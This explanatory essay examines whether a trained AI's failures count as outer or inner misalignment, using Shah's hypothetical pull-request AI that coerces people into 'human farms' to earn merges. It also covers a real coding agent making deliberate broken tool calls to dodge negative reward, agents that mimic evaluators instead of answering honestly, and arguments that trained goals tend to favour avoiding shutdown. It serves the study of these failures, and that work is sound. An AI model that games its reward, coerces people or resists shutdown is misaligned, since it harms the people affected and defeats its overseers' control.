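# Counterfactual feedback: what reward an AI system "would have" received in situations absent from training

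## What does it mean to ask what reward a system "would have" received?

Developers train many AI systems by giving their actions a score, called a reward, and adjusting the system to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Those scores cover only the situations that came up in training. Counterfactual feedback is the score that the same process would have given in a situation, or for an action, that never came up. Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what their designers intend, use this idea to explain why a trained system misbehaves in a new situation. They attribute the misbehaviour to the reward if it would have scored well, and to what the system learned if it would have scored badly. In January 2023 Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, argued that the question of what score the system would have received often has no answer until someone specifies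 which counterfactual they mean.

Shah's example is an AI that writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. People tell the AI in ordinary language what they need, and it writes the change. Human programmers then review the change and merge it if it is useful, and the AI gets a reward for each merge. Throughout training, the programmers judge every change correctly. In deployment, the AI builds what Shah calls human farms, where people must spend all day merging pull requests that add only useless print statements (lines that make a program display text).

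The failure could be blamed on either the learning or the reward. The case for blaming the learning is that every reward in training went to useful code, so the training data contain no error to correct, and a programmer who was free to choose would have rejected a heap of pointless print statements. The case for blaming the reward is that it arrived whenever a human merged something, the humans in the farms merge all day, and a reward that can be earned through coerced merges is a bad reward. Both arguments are consistent with everything that happened. They differ only on the reward for a captive programmer's merge of worthless code, which nobody ever gave.

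### Rewards and who gives them

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that has to learn to hold a room at 70°F. The situation, or state $s$, is the current temperature. The action $a$ is to turn the heater on or off. The reward function $r(s,a)$ is the rule that assigns a number to a situation and an action: here 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the system's own rule for choosing an action in each situation. At the start the thermostat flips the heater at random; over many rounds, the choices that bring in reward become more frequent. Formally, training looks for the policy that makes the following sum as large as possible on average:

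$$r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2,a_2) + \cdots$$

Each term is the reward at one step of a run, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The average is taken over the situations that occur in training. The training distribution is the range of these situations and how often each occurs, and a situation outside that range is "out of distribution". For example, a thermostat trained during a mild winter has never operated in a room at 20°F. The reward function still gives a value of 0 at that temperature, because someone wrote it as a formula that covers every temperature.

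Nobody knows how to write such a formula for "useful pull request" or "helpful answer", so developers ask people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. The reward model then does the scoring. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI language model whose training recipe fed into ChatGPT, used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, then 31,000 prompts to train the language model against it. In textbook reinforcement learning the reward is a fixed part of the environment, but here it starts as a person's opinion and becomes a network's estimate of that opinion, which makes it harder to say what "the" reward is.

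Training on programmers' approval is ordinary commercial practice. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that proposes the next edit, which the programmer can accept or reject. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate its reward with round numbers: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for a suggestion is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$, so a policy that maximises reward makes a suggestion only when it estimates that $p$ is above 0.25. Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learns from a broader set of user reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in March 2026 that this lets Cursor ship an improved version as often as every five hours. Neither product is close to being able to build farms,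 but both have the same structure as Shah's case. The reward depends on what a programmer does with the code, and the designers rely on that to track whether the code is good.

### Three objectives, two gaps

Locating a fault requires distinguishing three kinds of objective, which *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) takes from a 2018 article by Ortega, Maini and DeepMind's safety team. The ideal objective ("wishes") is a hypothetical one that describes the good behaviour the designers have in mind. The design objective ("blueprint") is the one they actually use to build the system, such as a reward function. The revealed objective ("behaviour") is the one that best describes what the system does. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a brief from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, makes the same distinction in plainer language.

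Outer misalignment is a mismatch between the ideal objective and the design objective. It usually shows up as specification gaming, where bad behaviour earns high reward. One real example is Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which calls tools to do things like read files or run commands. Cursor's engineers at first threw out training examples that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, which let it avoid the negative reward. The engineers fixed the design objective by counting broken calls as failures. All of this happened during training, so no one had to speculate about what the reward would have been.

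Inner misalignment is a mismatch between the design objective and the revealed objective. Its usual form is goal misgeneralization, where a system competently pursues a goal that fitted the training rewards but would not be rewarded in the new situation. Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated 3D world that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert bot. The reward was correct throughout, but when the researchers swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too, avoiding obstacles skilfully while accumulating negative reward.

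Two quite different policies can earn the same rewards in training, even when the feedback is faultless. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for the problem of training an AI to report honestly what it believes. An agent that gives whatever answer its evaluators would mark as true does as well as an honest one whenever the evaluators are right. So no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee the honest agent, even if the feedback in training is perfect. The farms therefore remain possible under Shah's stipulation that the programmers never err.

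An older pair of definitions, which Hubinger and colleagues proposed in 2019 and *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) repeats, places the inner gap between the training objective and a "mesa-objective", a goal that the trained model represents internally and searches for ways to achieve. The three-objective scheme defines the model's goal as the one that best describes its behaviour, so it can be applied without looking inside the network. The two-way split remains standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the origins of misalignment into "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralisation", and illustrates the second with CoinRun, a video game whose reward is a program.

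### The two-part test

Definitions in terms of gaps between objectives do not yet give a procedure. The usual one appears in Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment*, a post of July 2022. Train a policy until it gets high reward, put it in a different environment without any retraining, and watch. Ngo distinguishes four outcomes:

| Behaviour in the new environment | Original reward there | Verdict |
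|---|---|---|
| Incompetent | not needed | Capability generalization failure |
| Competent and desirable | not needed | Aligned |
| Competent and undesirable | High | Outer misalignment |
| Competent and undesirable | Low | Inner misalignment |

The last two rows give the test most people have in mind when they call a failure outer or inner. The word "undesirable" matters in the fourth row because, without it, a policy that ignored a bad reward and did what people wanted would count as inner misaligned, which Ngo thinks would be strange.

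Two problems arise even within the training distribution. The first is deciding how low a reward must be to count as low. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that a 2022 definition of goal misgeneralization formally specifies what makes a policy goal-directed but not what counts as low reward. This problem is fairly minor, because people who have the numbers can at least argue about a cutoff. The second problem is tampering. A policy might interfere with the reward mechanism and so receive a high score for behaviour that an intact mechanism would have scored very low. Ngo puts such cases in a separate category. The farms come close to that category, since there the mechanism is a person and the interference is captivity. Ngo allows that manipulating human supervisors during training could be called tampering, but decides that for most purposes it is similar enough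 to other misbehaviour to stay in the two ordinary categories. By that reasoning, the farms still belong in the last two rows of the table.

### The missing entry

The AI's behavior in deployment is competent and plainly undesirable, so whether the failure is inner or outer depends on the middle column. Filling in that column requires knowing the design objective, and Shah's story is consistent with two. If the objective was how well a change implements the requested feature, as judged by a human programmer, the farms' output scores low and the failure is inner. If it was the probability that a programmer merges the change, the farms' output scores very high and the failure is outer. Training could not have distinguished the two objectives, because the programmers merged only the useful changes and all of them, so the rewards were identical under both.

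Shah's point is that knowing exactly what happened does not help. The key problem, in his words, is that we do not know what rewards we "would have" provided in situations that did not occur in training, and saying anything definite about them requires us to "choose some specific counterfactual". After that choice the failure falls into one category or the other in a well-defined way. (In CoinRun and similar toy cases the choice is so obvious that people make it without noticing.)

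That wording combines two complaints. "We do not know" suggests a hidden fact that more investigation might uncover, while "choose" suggests that there is no fact to find until someone specifies what the question means. The argument depends on the second, stronger complaint. "What would the programmers have done?" is incomplete, just as "how far is it?" is incomplete without a starting point, because it doesn't specify whether the programmers are free people looking over an odd submission or prisoners in the farm. This casts doubt only on which of two labels the disaster gets, not on whether the farms are bad or the AI is misaligned.

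Ngo had raised much of this problem six months earlier in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, noting that the four-outcome scheme requires evaluating the original reward function in the new environment. Ngo thought this reasonable when the environments are fairly similar, as with playing Go against a program and then against a person, or when the reward is fairly general, as when it rests on human evaluation. But the most worrying failures come from policies that stay competent very far from their training, as when they move from simulation to the real world or from one task to another. Under shifts of that size, Ngo wrote, there may be "many reasonable ways" to extend the reward function, even for human evaluators, and the distinction between the two kinds of failure becomes less clear. Ngo treats this as a matter of degree that gets worse with distance from training, whereas Shah argues that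 the distinction logically always depends on some counterfactual, and that distance only makes people disagree about which one to use.

Between those two posts, Shah had himself classified a very similar story. *Goal Misgeneralization*, from October 2022, describes a hypothetical AI trained on programmers' comparisons of pull requests. The AI ends up pursuing clicks on the merge button, so it breaks into financial systems, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click. Shah and colleagues classify this as goal misgeneralization, which makes it an inner failure. That label is right if the blueprint was "implements the desired features", as they stipulate. If they had written down "gets merged" instead, the same events would have been specification gaming.

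The difficulty also arises in the same paper's example of a real system, InstructGPT. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues speculated that its training had included few harmful questions, so the goal "provide an informative answer" fitted the rewards just as well as the intended goal of being informative only when that does no harm. That would make the answer a case of goal misgeneralization. But during training OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, so they might well have preferred the detailed advice if they had seen it, in which case the fault would lie in the feedback. One InstructGPT author guessed that the rewards for such answers had probably been quite noisy, with some labellers favouring them and others not. Shah and colleagues listed the case only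 as a "possible example" of goal misgeneralization.

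## Why do the rewards given in training not settle the rewards for new situations?

Two yes/no facts about a pull request are enough to reproduce the puzzle in Shah's story: whether the change is useful, and whether a programmer merges it. Together they make four kinds of pull request. Because the programmers in the story never err, only two of those kinds occur in training. Useful changes get merged and earn a reward of 1, while useless changes stay unmerged and earn 0. A reward function, however, has to assign a number to all four kinds. If the only permitted numbers are 0 and 1, four functions agree with everything that happened:

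| Reward function | Useful, merged (seen) | Useless, unmerged (seen) | Useful, unmerged (never seen) | Useless, merged (never seen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for usefulness | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pay for merges | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pay only for both together | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay for either | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last column describes what the farms produce. Two of the functions give it 0 and two give it 1. More data of the same sort would not help, since all four functions give the same rewards to the two familiar kinds. Seeing the reward for a single useless change that somebody merged would eliminate two of the four, but in the story, no such event happens during training.

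The record of rewards also can't settle whether the real function rewards merges or usefulness. One could argue that it must reward merges, because a merge physically triggers the reward. The designers could reply that they used the merge button to measure usefulness, much as a doctor uses a thermometer to detect fever. A thermometer held against a lamp reads high even if nobody has a fever, and a merge can likewise trigger the reward even if the work isn't useful.

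If $k$ kinds of situation never came up in training, each could have a reward of 0 or 1 independently of the others, so $2^k$ reward functions fit the training data. Ten unseen kinds leave 1,024 functions, and twenty leave more than a million. The size of $k$ also depends on how finely one describes the situations. If the description includes a third fact, whether the programmer is free to refuse, there are eight kinds of pull request. Training still covers only two of them, because every programmer in training was free, so six are unseen and 64 functions fit. Half of those give a reward of 1 to a useless change merged by a captive. In the original table, that merge and a free programmer's mistaken merge were the same kind of situation.

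Assuming that the reward follows a simple formula helps less than one might hope. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which is about robots that learn what people want, makes the common assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of features, with a limit on the overall size of the weights. For pull requests that would be

$$r = w_1 \cdot \text{useful} + w_2 \cdot \text{merged}, \qquad w_1^2 + w_2^2 \le 1.$$

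Training establishes only that $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. The formula rules out the "both" and "either" rows of the table, but the reward for a useless merged change is $w_2$, which can be anything from 0 to 1. *Asking Smarter Questions* describes features whose weights are left open in this way as underspecified, and builds on earlier work in which robots detect them from statistical patterns in the teaching data. The pattern here would be easy to spot, since the two features always occur together. Spotting it shows that there is something to ask the designers, but not how they would answer.

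### What the system learned and what the designers were rewarding

The rows of the table can be read either as goals that the AI might have learned to pursue or as reward functions that the designers might have been applying. Discussions of misalignment often conflate the two. Training leaves open both which goal the AI learned and which reward function the designers were applying, but for different reasons, and one can be settled without the other.

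An experiment by Shah and colleagues shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when there is no doubt about the reward. They trained agents in a small grid world where apples earned a reward of +1 and collisions with monsters earned −1. Agents could also pick up shields, which protected them from monsters but earned nothing. One agent trained on episodes of only 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was useful. In test episodes of 200 steps, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, and this one then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

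The program specifies that a shield is worth zero in a grid without monsters. The training data contained evidence of this, since the agent had received rewards for apples and never for a shield. The agent could still learn to overvalue shields because doing so worked well in 25-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost identically to one trained on 200-step episodes.

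The farms can present the opposite situation. Suppose researchers examine the AI's network and establish beyond doubt that it pursues merges. They would then know what the system learned, but they couldn't tell from the network whether the designers were rewarding merges or usefulness, which is the question behind Shah's argument. Most of the formal work is about the learned goal, so we need to check carefully how much of it applies to what the designers were rewarding.

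### How open is the learned goal?

Shah and colleagues explain that when several policies fit the training data equally well, which one training produces depends partly on chance, such as the random initial values of the network's parameters. It also depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training method to produce some solutions rather than others.

A fixed, programmatic reward doesn't prevent this. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents playing CoinRun received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else, yet they learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin usually was. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) proves the same point for models whose answers a program checks. It constructs two policies that behave identically on every answer format used in training, so both earn the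 maximum reward. When a prompt requests a format that training never included, one policy gives the right answer in an old format and the other gives it in the new one. The result concerns the training objective, so it holds for any training algorithm, and more data in the old formats would not distinguish the two policies.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, go from counting the goals that fit training to estimating which one a system will learn. They separate the states an agent visited in training from those it did not. Their "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in the visited states is optimal. Shuffling the rewards of unvisited states keeps a function in the set, because those rewards played no part in training. As an explicit simplification, they assume that training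 is equally likely to pick any goal in the set. They then consider an agent in a new state where it can either shut down or carry on.

Suppose a goal gives a reward of 20 for the shutdown state, which the agent can visit only once, and 1 for some other state, which it can revisit at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, endless visits are worth ten times a single one ($1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$), so shutting down is worth 20 and carrying on is worth 10. Swapping the two rewards produces a goal that fits the training data equally well, but now carrying on is worth 200 and shutting down is worth 1. When $n$ states are available for such swaps, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals that fit the training data favour avoiding shutdown, which means at least half for one such state and at least 90% for nine.

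The arithmetic is correct, but the equal probabilities are hard to defend. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) imagines a person finding an unattended pet albino snake, who could steal it, kill it, use it to scare children or walk away. Listing more options hardly lowers the chance that a decent person walks away, because people apply what they have learned about other people's property to animals they have never met. Thorstad argues that modern networks also learn general features, such as what theft is, and that a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

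Experiments on much simpler systems support at least part of this. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find one particular object in a maze, such as a red cross, with a reward of +1 for reaching it and −0.1 for every other step. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. The choices were fairly orderly, even though training had not constrained them. The researchers fitted a single score for each object to part of the data, and these scores correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Agents that went through a second stage of training with a different goal still partly favoured features of the first.

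So $2^k$ is the number of possibilities consistent with the rewards, but it is a poor guide to what a system will do. A network's inductive bias can make one of a million compatible goals far more likely than the rest, though the favored goal may still be the wrong one.

A network's tendencies, such as noticing shapes before colours, don't narrow down the designers' reward function, because they have no bearing on what the designers would have approved. Evidence about that has to come from the designers' instructions (such as those OpenAI gave its labellers for InstructGPT), their habits, and what they say they wanted.

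### Inferring a reward function from evidence

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers the reward function behind an agent's behaviour. The agent can be a trained AI or a programmer who merges some changes and rejects others, so the results also apply to an AI's designers.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two reasons why behaviour fails to identify a reward function. One of them, representational unidentifiability, arises because different numbers can express the same incentives. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A constant reward also fits any behaviour, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Amin and Singh regard these ambiguities as superficial.

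Experimental unidentifiability is the more serious problem. It arises when the observer hasn't yet seen the subject face a choice that would distinguish between two genuinely different sets of incentives. In one example, an agent on a grid always takes a shortest path to a square $x$. This could be because only $x$ is rewarding, or because another square, $y$, is also rewarding, but less so, and the agent passes through it whenever it lies on a shortest path to $x$. Moving the walls could distinguish these explanations, for instance if the agent then prefers $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most 4. "Useful" and "merged" are ambiguous in the same way, because no situation in training has separated them. By contrast, doubling every reward in the pull-request table would be only a representational change.

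An experimenter who can rearrange the world at will can remove experimental unidentifiability in few experiments. Each experiment can offer the subject many choices between pairs of states at once, which halves the number of candidates for the best state. Ten experiments find the best of about a thousand states, and ten more find the worst. For each remaining state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds according to the answer. Each round tests all these states at once and halves the error in their estimated rewards, so seven rounds bring the error below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of experiments grows only in proportion to $\log(d/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error.

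Real experimenters have less freedom. Amin and Singh simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. Even the best approach that used a single maze got the reward of at least one square wrong by more than 5, on a scale where the highest reward was 10.

This optimistic result also assumes that the subject carries one fixed reward function from maze to maze, which the experiments uncover. Programmers' approval may not work like that. A free programmer and a captive one can give opposite verdicts on the same useless change, so running both experiments produces two answers, and somebody still has to decide which one counts. The experimenter could include captivity in the description of the state, as in the version of the pull-request example with three facts. One function would then fit both verdicts, but it would reward merges in the farms, and the designers might well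 deny that it was ever the function they intended.

Even evidence richer than behaviour doesn't determine the rewards for new situations. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) analysed what could be learned from unlimited data of various kinds. A learner given the exact total reward of every run possible in the training environment can work out the rewards of the steps in those runs, apart from adjustments that cancel out over a whole run. The rewards of steps that no run can reach remain completely undetermined, an ambiguity they call masking. Unlimited human comparisons between runs, an idealised version of the data used to train reward models, don't determine those rewards either. They conclude that if the new environment contains very different situations, the learned reward will depend mostly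 on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm. A reward model's score for the farms would therefore be an extrapolation, and another reward model trained on the same comparisons could extrapolate differently.

Smaller changes can also cause trouble when the evidence reveals only average rewards, which is the most that observing a person's choices can reveal. Suppose an action leads to outcome A half the time and outcome B the other half, with an average reward of 0.5. The rewards for A and B could be 1 and 0, or 0 and 1, or 10 and −9. If A starts to occur 90% of the time, the average becomes 0.9, 0.1 or 8.1, respectively. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the odds have changed, for any new average, some reward function fits the old evidence and produces that average. The proof relies on letting the reward depend on the outcome as well as the action, as it does in Shah's story,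 where the reward depends on what the programmer does with the change.

### The evaluation simulator

Friedl and colleagues study rewards that come from an evaluator who can be wrong. In one of their examples, an agent learns to label code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's labels, all of which are right. Later the agent is given adversarial code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to detect. An agent that reports whether the code is correct and one that reports what the engineer would say would give the same answers throughout training but opposite answers on the adversarial code. Friedl and colleagues call the second kind of agent an evaluation simulator. Their example has the same structure as the pull-request table, with "correct" replacing "useful" and "labelled correct" replacing "merged", and the code with subtle bugs belongs in the last column.

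To prove a general result, Friedl and colleagues represent the environment as a causal influence diagram, a network of variables connected by arrows from causes to effects. Most of the variables are facts about the world, one is the agent's decision, and one is the score $U$ that training maximises. A change of circumstances replaces the rules that generate one or more of the variables. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of circumstances available for training. There is what they call goal-environment ambiguity between $U$ and another score $\tilde U$ if both scores have the same optimal policies in all the circumstances in $\mathcal{S}$. The score $\tilde U$ diverges substantially from $U$ if, in some circumstances, every optimal policy for $\tilde U$ does very badly on $U$. Goal misgeneralization means that an agent is optimal for $U$ in training, but in new circumstances is optimal for some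 other score and does very badly on $U$.

The proof of the central lemma uses an agent that is optimal for $\tilde U$ in all circumstances. The two scores have the same optimal policies within $\mathcal{S}$, so this agent is also optimal for $U$ there, and training gives no grounds for rejecting it. But where the scores diverge, it does very badly on $U$. So if a training strategy might produce any agent that is fully capable on $\mathcal{S}$, it might produce this one.

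Two theorems apply this approach to evaluators. The first covers an evaluator who makes learnable mistakes during training, which the agent can predict from the information it has. Suppose 90% of the snippets with a certain recognisable pattern are broken, but the engineer passes 80% of all snippets with that pattern. An agent that calls such a snippet broken is probably right but earns the reward only 20% of the time, whereas calling it correct earns the reward 80% of the time. Every fully capable agent will therefore simulate the engineer. In this case the rewards given in training were themselves wrong, so the fault can be found without a counterfactual.

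The second is the impossibility theorem about faultless training feedback, which assumes an evaluator who would make mistakes elsewhere. It shows only that a strategy indifferent between capable agents may produce the evaluation simulator. This "may" is weak because Friedl and colleagues define indifference partly in terms of ignorance, meaning that as far as the developers know, the algorithm could output either agent. The theorem gives no probability for the bad outcome. It would not apply to a training method whose inductive bias reliably favoured honest agents, although the developers would need some reason to believe they had such a method.

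The results also assume that the agent and the developers share the same set of variables, that every question asks for the value of one variable, and that the agent is never mistaken about what it directly observes. The theorem about learnable mistakes further requires that the agent's decision doesn't influence the rest of the environment that determines its score. That condition clearly fails in the farms, where the AI gets its merges by changing the programmers' circumstances. The lemma doesn't need this condition, so the basic argument about ambiguous goals still applies to the farms.

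The most important assumption for Shah's question is that the training objective $U$ is given, which in the formal model means it has a definite value in all circumstances, including those that never occur in training. The proofs therefore show that the learned goal is left open, but they assume that the designers' reward function is already settled for new situations.

Even so, the impossibility theorem illustrates how much depends on that function. Its statement takes the evaluator's best guess as the training objective, but its proof uses the reward for true answers as $U$ and the reward for agreeing with the evaluator as the divergent $\tilde U$. The conclusion holds either way, because both agents are optimal in training and an indifferent strategy may produce either. However, the choice of $U$ determines whether the failure is inner or outer. If $U$ rewards true answers, an agent that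 approves the adversarial code has misgeneralised, which is an inner failure. The failure is outer if $U$ rewards agreement with the engineer, since the same agent then gets full reward on the adversarial code while the honest agent gets none. Because the engineer's training labels are all correct, they fit both versions of $U$ equally well.

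## Which counterfactual can be chosen, and how does the verdict change?

Nobody recorded a reward for a useless pull request that a captive programmer merged, so any reward assigned to it is a claim about what would have happened in other circumstances. Philosophers call such claims counterfactuals and have argued for decades about what makes them true. They developed their theories using examples about unstruck matches, Roman generals and opera composers, so applying them to rewards takes some extra reasoning, but the theories help locate the ambiguity in the farms.

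### The nearest possible world

"If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true of an ordinary match, but only because the room contains oxygen, the match is dry and there is little wind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) traces much of the later debate to Nelson Goodman, who asked in 1947 which background facts we assume when we judge such a sentence. We can't assume all the actual facts, because one of them is that the match did not light. Assuming only the facts that would still have held if someone had struck the match doesn't help, because identifying those facts requires judging another counterfactual.

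Stalnaker's *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968) replaced the list of facts with a possible world, a complete way that things could have been. The counterfactual is true if the match lights in a world where someone strikes it and which otherwise "differs minimally" from the actual one. Formally, a selection function $f$ takes a supposition $A$ and the actual world $\alpha$, and returns one world $f(A,\alpha)$ in which $A$ is true. "If $A$, then $B$" is true when $B$ is true in that world.

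Stalnaker put several conditions on $f$ but did not expect them to single out one function. The logic of conditionals and all the facts together may not determine whether a counterfactual is true, which Stalnaker called the pragmatic problem. The context and the speaker's purpose must then settle it. In an example from W. V. Quine, someone asks what Caesar would have used if he had been in charge during the Korean War. "The atom bomb" sounds right if the conversation is about Caesar's brutality, and "catapults" if it is about his weaponry. No discovery about Caesar or Korea would show that either answer was wrong. Shah's claim about rewards has the same form, since full knowledge of what happened in the farms does not determine the reward until someone says what to hold fixed.

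For the farms, "what reward would it have received?" could mean either of two questions. One of Stalnaker's conditions, that $f$ must return the actual world if the supposition is already true, helps to separate them. Captive programmers really do review the useless change and merge it, so we don't need another world to find out what they do. Only the reward is hypothetical, because training has ended. The first question is what the reward would have been if the developers had left it switched on. The nearest world where they did so differs little otherwise from the actual one, so the captives merge the change and the reward is 1. The second question is what the reward would have been if the same change had turned up in the review queue during training. In the nearest world where that happens, free programmers review the change and, if their record of correct judgements continues, reject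 it, so the reward is 0.

Adding detail to a supposition can also reverse the answer. If a programmer had reviewed the useless change, they would have rejected it. If that programmer had been a captive, the change would have gone through. If the captive could have voted in secret, they would have rejected it. All three claims can be true together, so two people who quote different ones in an argument about the farms may still agree about how any programmer would behave.

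Choosing the imagined situation most like the real one can seem to give the wrong verdict. David Lewis proposed a similar rule in 1973, ranking worlds by their overall similarity to the actual world. Kit Fine objected with a case in which Richard Nixon has a button that launches nuclear missiles but never presses it. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war" seems true. Yet a world where he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles is far more like ours than a world ruined by nuclear war, so ranking by overall similarity would make the sentence false.

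In 1979 Lewis answered with a ranked list of priorities: avoid large violations of natural law, then match actual history exactly over as large a region as possible, then avoid small violations. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing, so a short circuit that needs its own small miracle no longer makes a world closer. The list still has trouble with some cases. Suppose you decline a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads. "If you had bet, you would have won" sounds right, but only if we hold the result of the toss fixed, and Lewis admitted he didn't know what to make of such examples.

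Lewis's priorities support both of the answers already given for the farms. History stays the same until the developers leave the reward on, or until the strange submission arrives during training, and later events follow from that change. The priorities rank worlds for a given supposition, so they don't determine which supposition to use. Overall resemblance doesn't determine it either, because a world with free programmers is more like training and a world with captives is more like deployment.

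### When no world is nearest

Even a carefully stated supposition can fit two counterfactuals equally well. Bizet was French and Verdi was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian or Verdi French? *What If Bizet and Verdi had Been Compatriots?* finds no good reason to treat either the world where both are Italian or the world where both are French as closer to the actual world. Rieger quotes Quine, who introduced the example, wondering whether a coherent theory of such conditionals is possible.

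Lewis accepted the tie. As Hannikainen describes, Lewis denied both that Bizet would have been Italian and that he would not have been. That means giving up the principle that, under any possible supposition, either $B$ would have been true or its negation would have been. Stalnaker kept the principle and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles*, treated similarity as vague. Each way of making it precise makes one of the two Bizet and Verdi sentences true, but nothing determines which way is correct.

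The farms can produce the same kind of tie. Suppose we ask whether the programmers would have merged the useless change if those who reviewed code in training and those who reviewed it in deployment had worked under the same conditions. They could all have been free, or they could all have been captives. On Lewis's account, it is false that they would have merged the change and also false that they would have rejected it, so the usual test can't classify the failure. On Stalnaker's account, "the failure is either outer or inner" is true, but neither label is definitely correct.

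### Setting some variables and keeping others

Many scientists and AI researchers use causal models instead of similarity, an approach that Judea Pearl did much to develop. A causal model contains variables and equations that describe how some variables depend on others. To evaluate a counterfactual, we intervene by cutting the links leading into the variable we want to change, setting its value, and recalculating everything that depends on it. Variables that don't depend on it keep their actual values.

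The farms need only a small model. Let $U$ be 1 if the change is useful and $F$ be 1 if the programmer is free to refuse it. The AI's behaviour determines both, because the AI writes the code and builds the farms. Let $J$ be 1 if the programmer judges the change useful, $M$ be 1 if the programmer merges it, and $R$ be the reward. The story then gives these equations:

$$J = U, \qquad M = \max(J,\; 1-F), \qquad R = M.$$

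Programmers in this model judge correctly whether code is useful. A free programmer merges code that seems useful, a captive programmer merges everything, and each merge brings a reward. In the farms, the code is not useful ($U=0$) and the programmers are not free ($F=0$), so they judge the code useless ($J=0$) but merge it anyway ($M=1$), which brings a reward ($R=1$).

If we set $F$ to 1, we cut its link to the AI's behaviour but leave the code as it is. The programmer still judges the change useless but is free to act on that judgement, so $M=0$ and $R=0$. If we intervene further back and make the AI behave as it did in training, both $F$ and $U$ become 1. The reward returns to 1, but for a useful change, so this doesn't answer our question about the useless one. All these calculations use the same equations, and the answer depends on which variable we set.

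Causal models don't remove the need for counterfactual knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes an open dispute over whether anyone can understand the equations without counterfactuals, and the equation for $M$ illustrates the worry. Every programmer in training was free, so the simpler equation $M=J$ fits the training data equally well. We know about the term $1-F$ only from what captives do in Shah's story. The method also doesn't determine whether to set $F$ to 0 or 1. Its main advantage is that people have to write down what they are changing. An argument over "outer" and "inner" then becomes one over whether the reviewers in the hypothetical case should be free.

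### The rule behind the programmers' judgements

After we fix the programmers' circumstances, we may still disagree about which standard they were applying. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains an argument that a person's past behaviour can't settle this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) presents it with an example from arithmetic. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and you now answer 125 to "68 + 57". A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", which matches addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All your past answers fit both rules. Recalling a general instruction you learned at school doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret its words in the same way.

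Kripke raised several objections to the obvious reply that you meant addition because you are disposed to give sums, including sums you have never been asked for. Your dispositions are finite because some numbers are too long for you to take in before you die, so they don't distinguish addition from a rule that differs from it only for those numbers. They also include mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry will answer 28 to "19 + 19". If dispositions fix the rule, this person is following a slightly different rule and 28 is not a mistake. Finally, a rule determines what you should answer, which doesn't follow from what you are disposed to answer.

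The same reasoning applies to programmers' reviews. No programmer has a settled reaction to a pull request that would take a thousand years to read. Many programmers are disposed to approve long changes with little scrutiny late on a Friday, and if their dispositions define the standard, those changes meet it. Shah's stipulation that programmers never err covers only the reviews that took place in training. Most programmers are disposed to merge nearly anything under threat. A complete list of their dispositions would include these coerced merges, but it wouldn't show whether they follow the programmers' standard or violate it.

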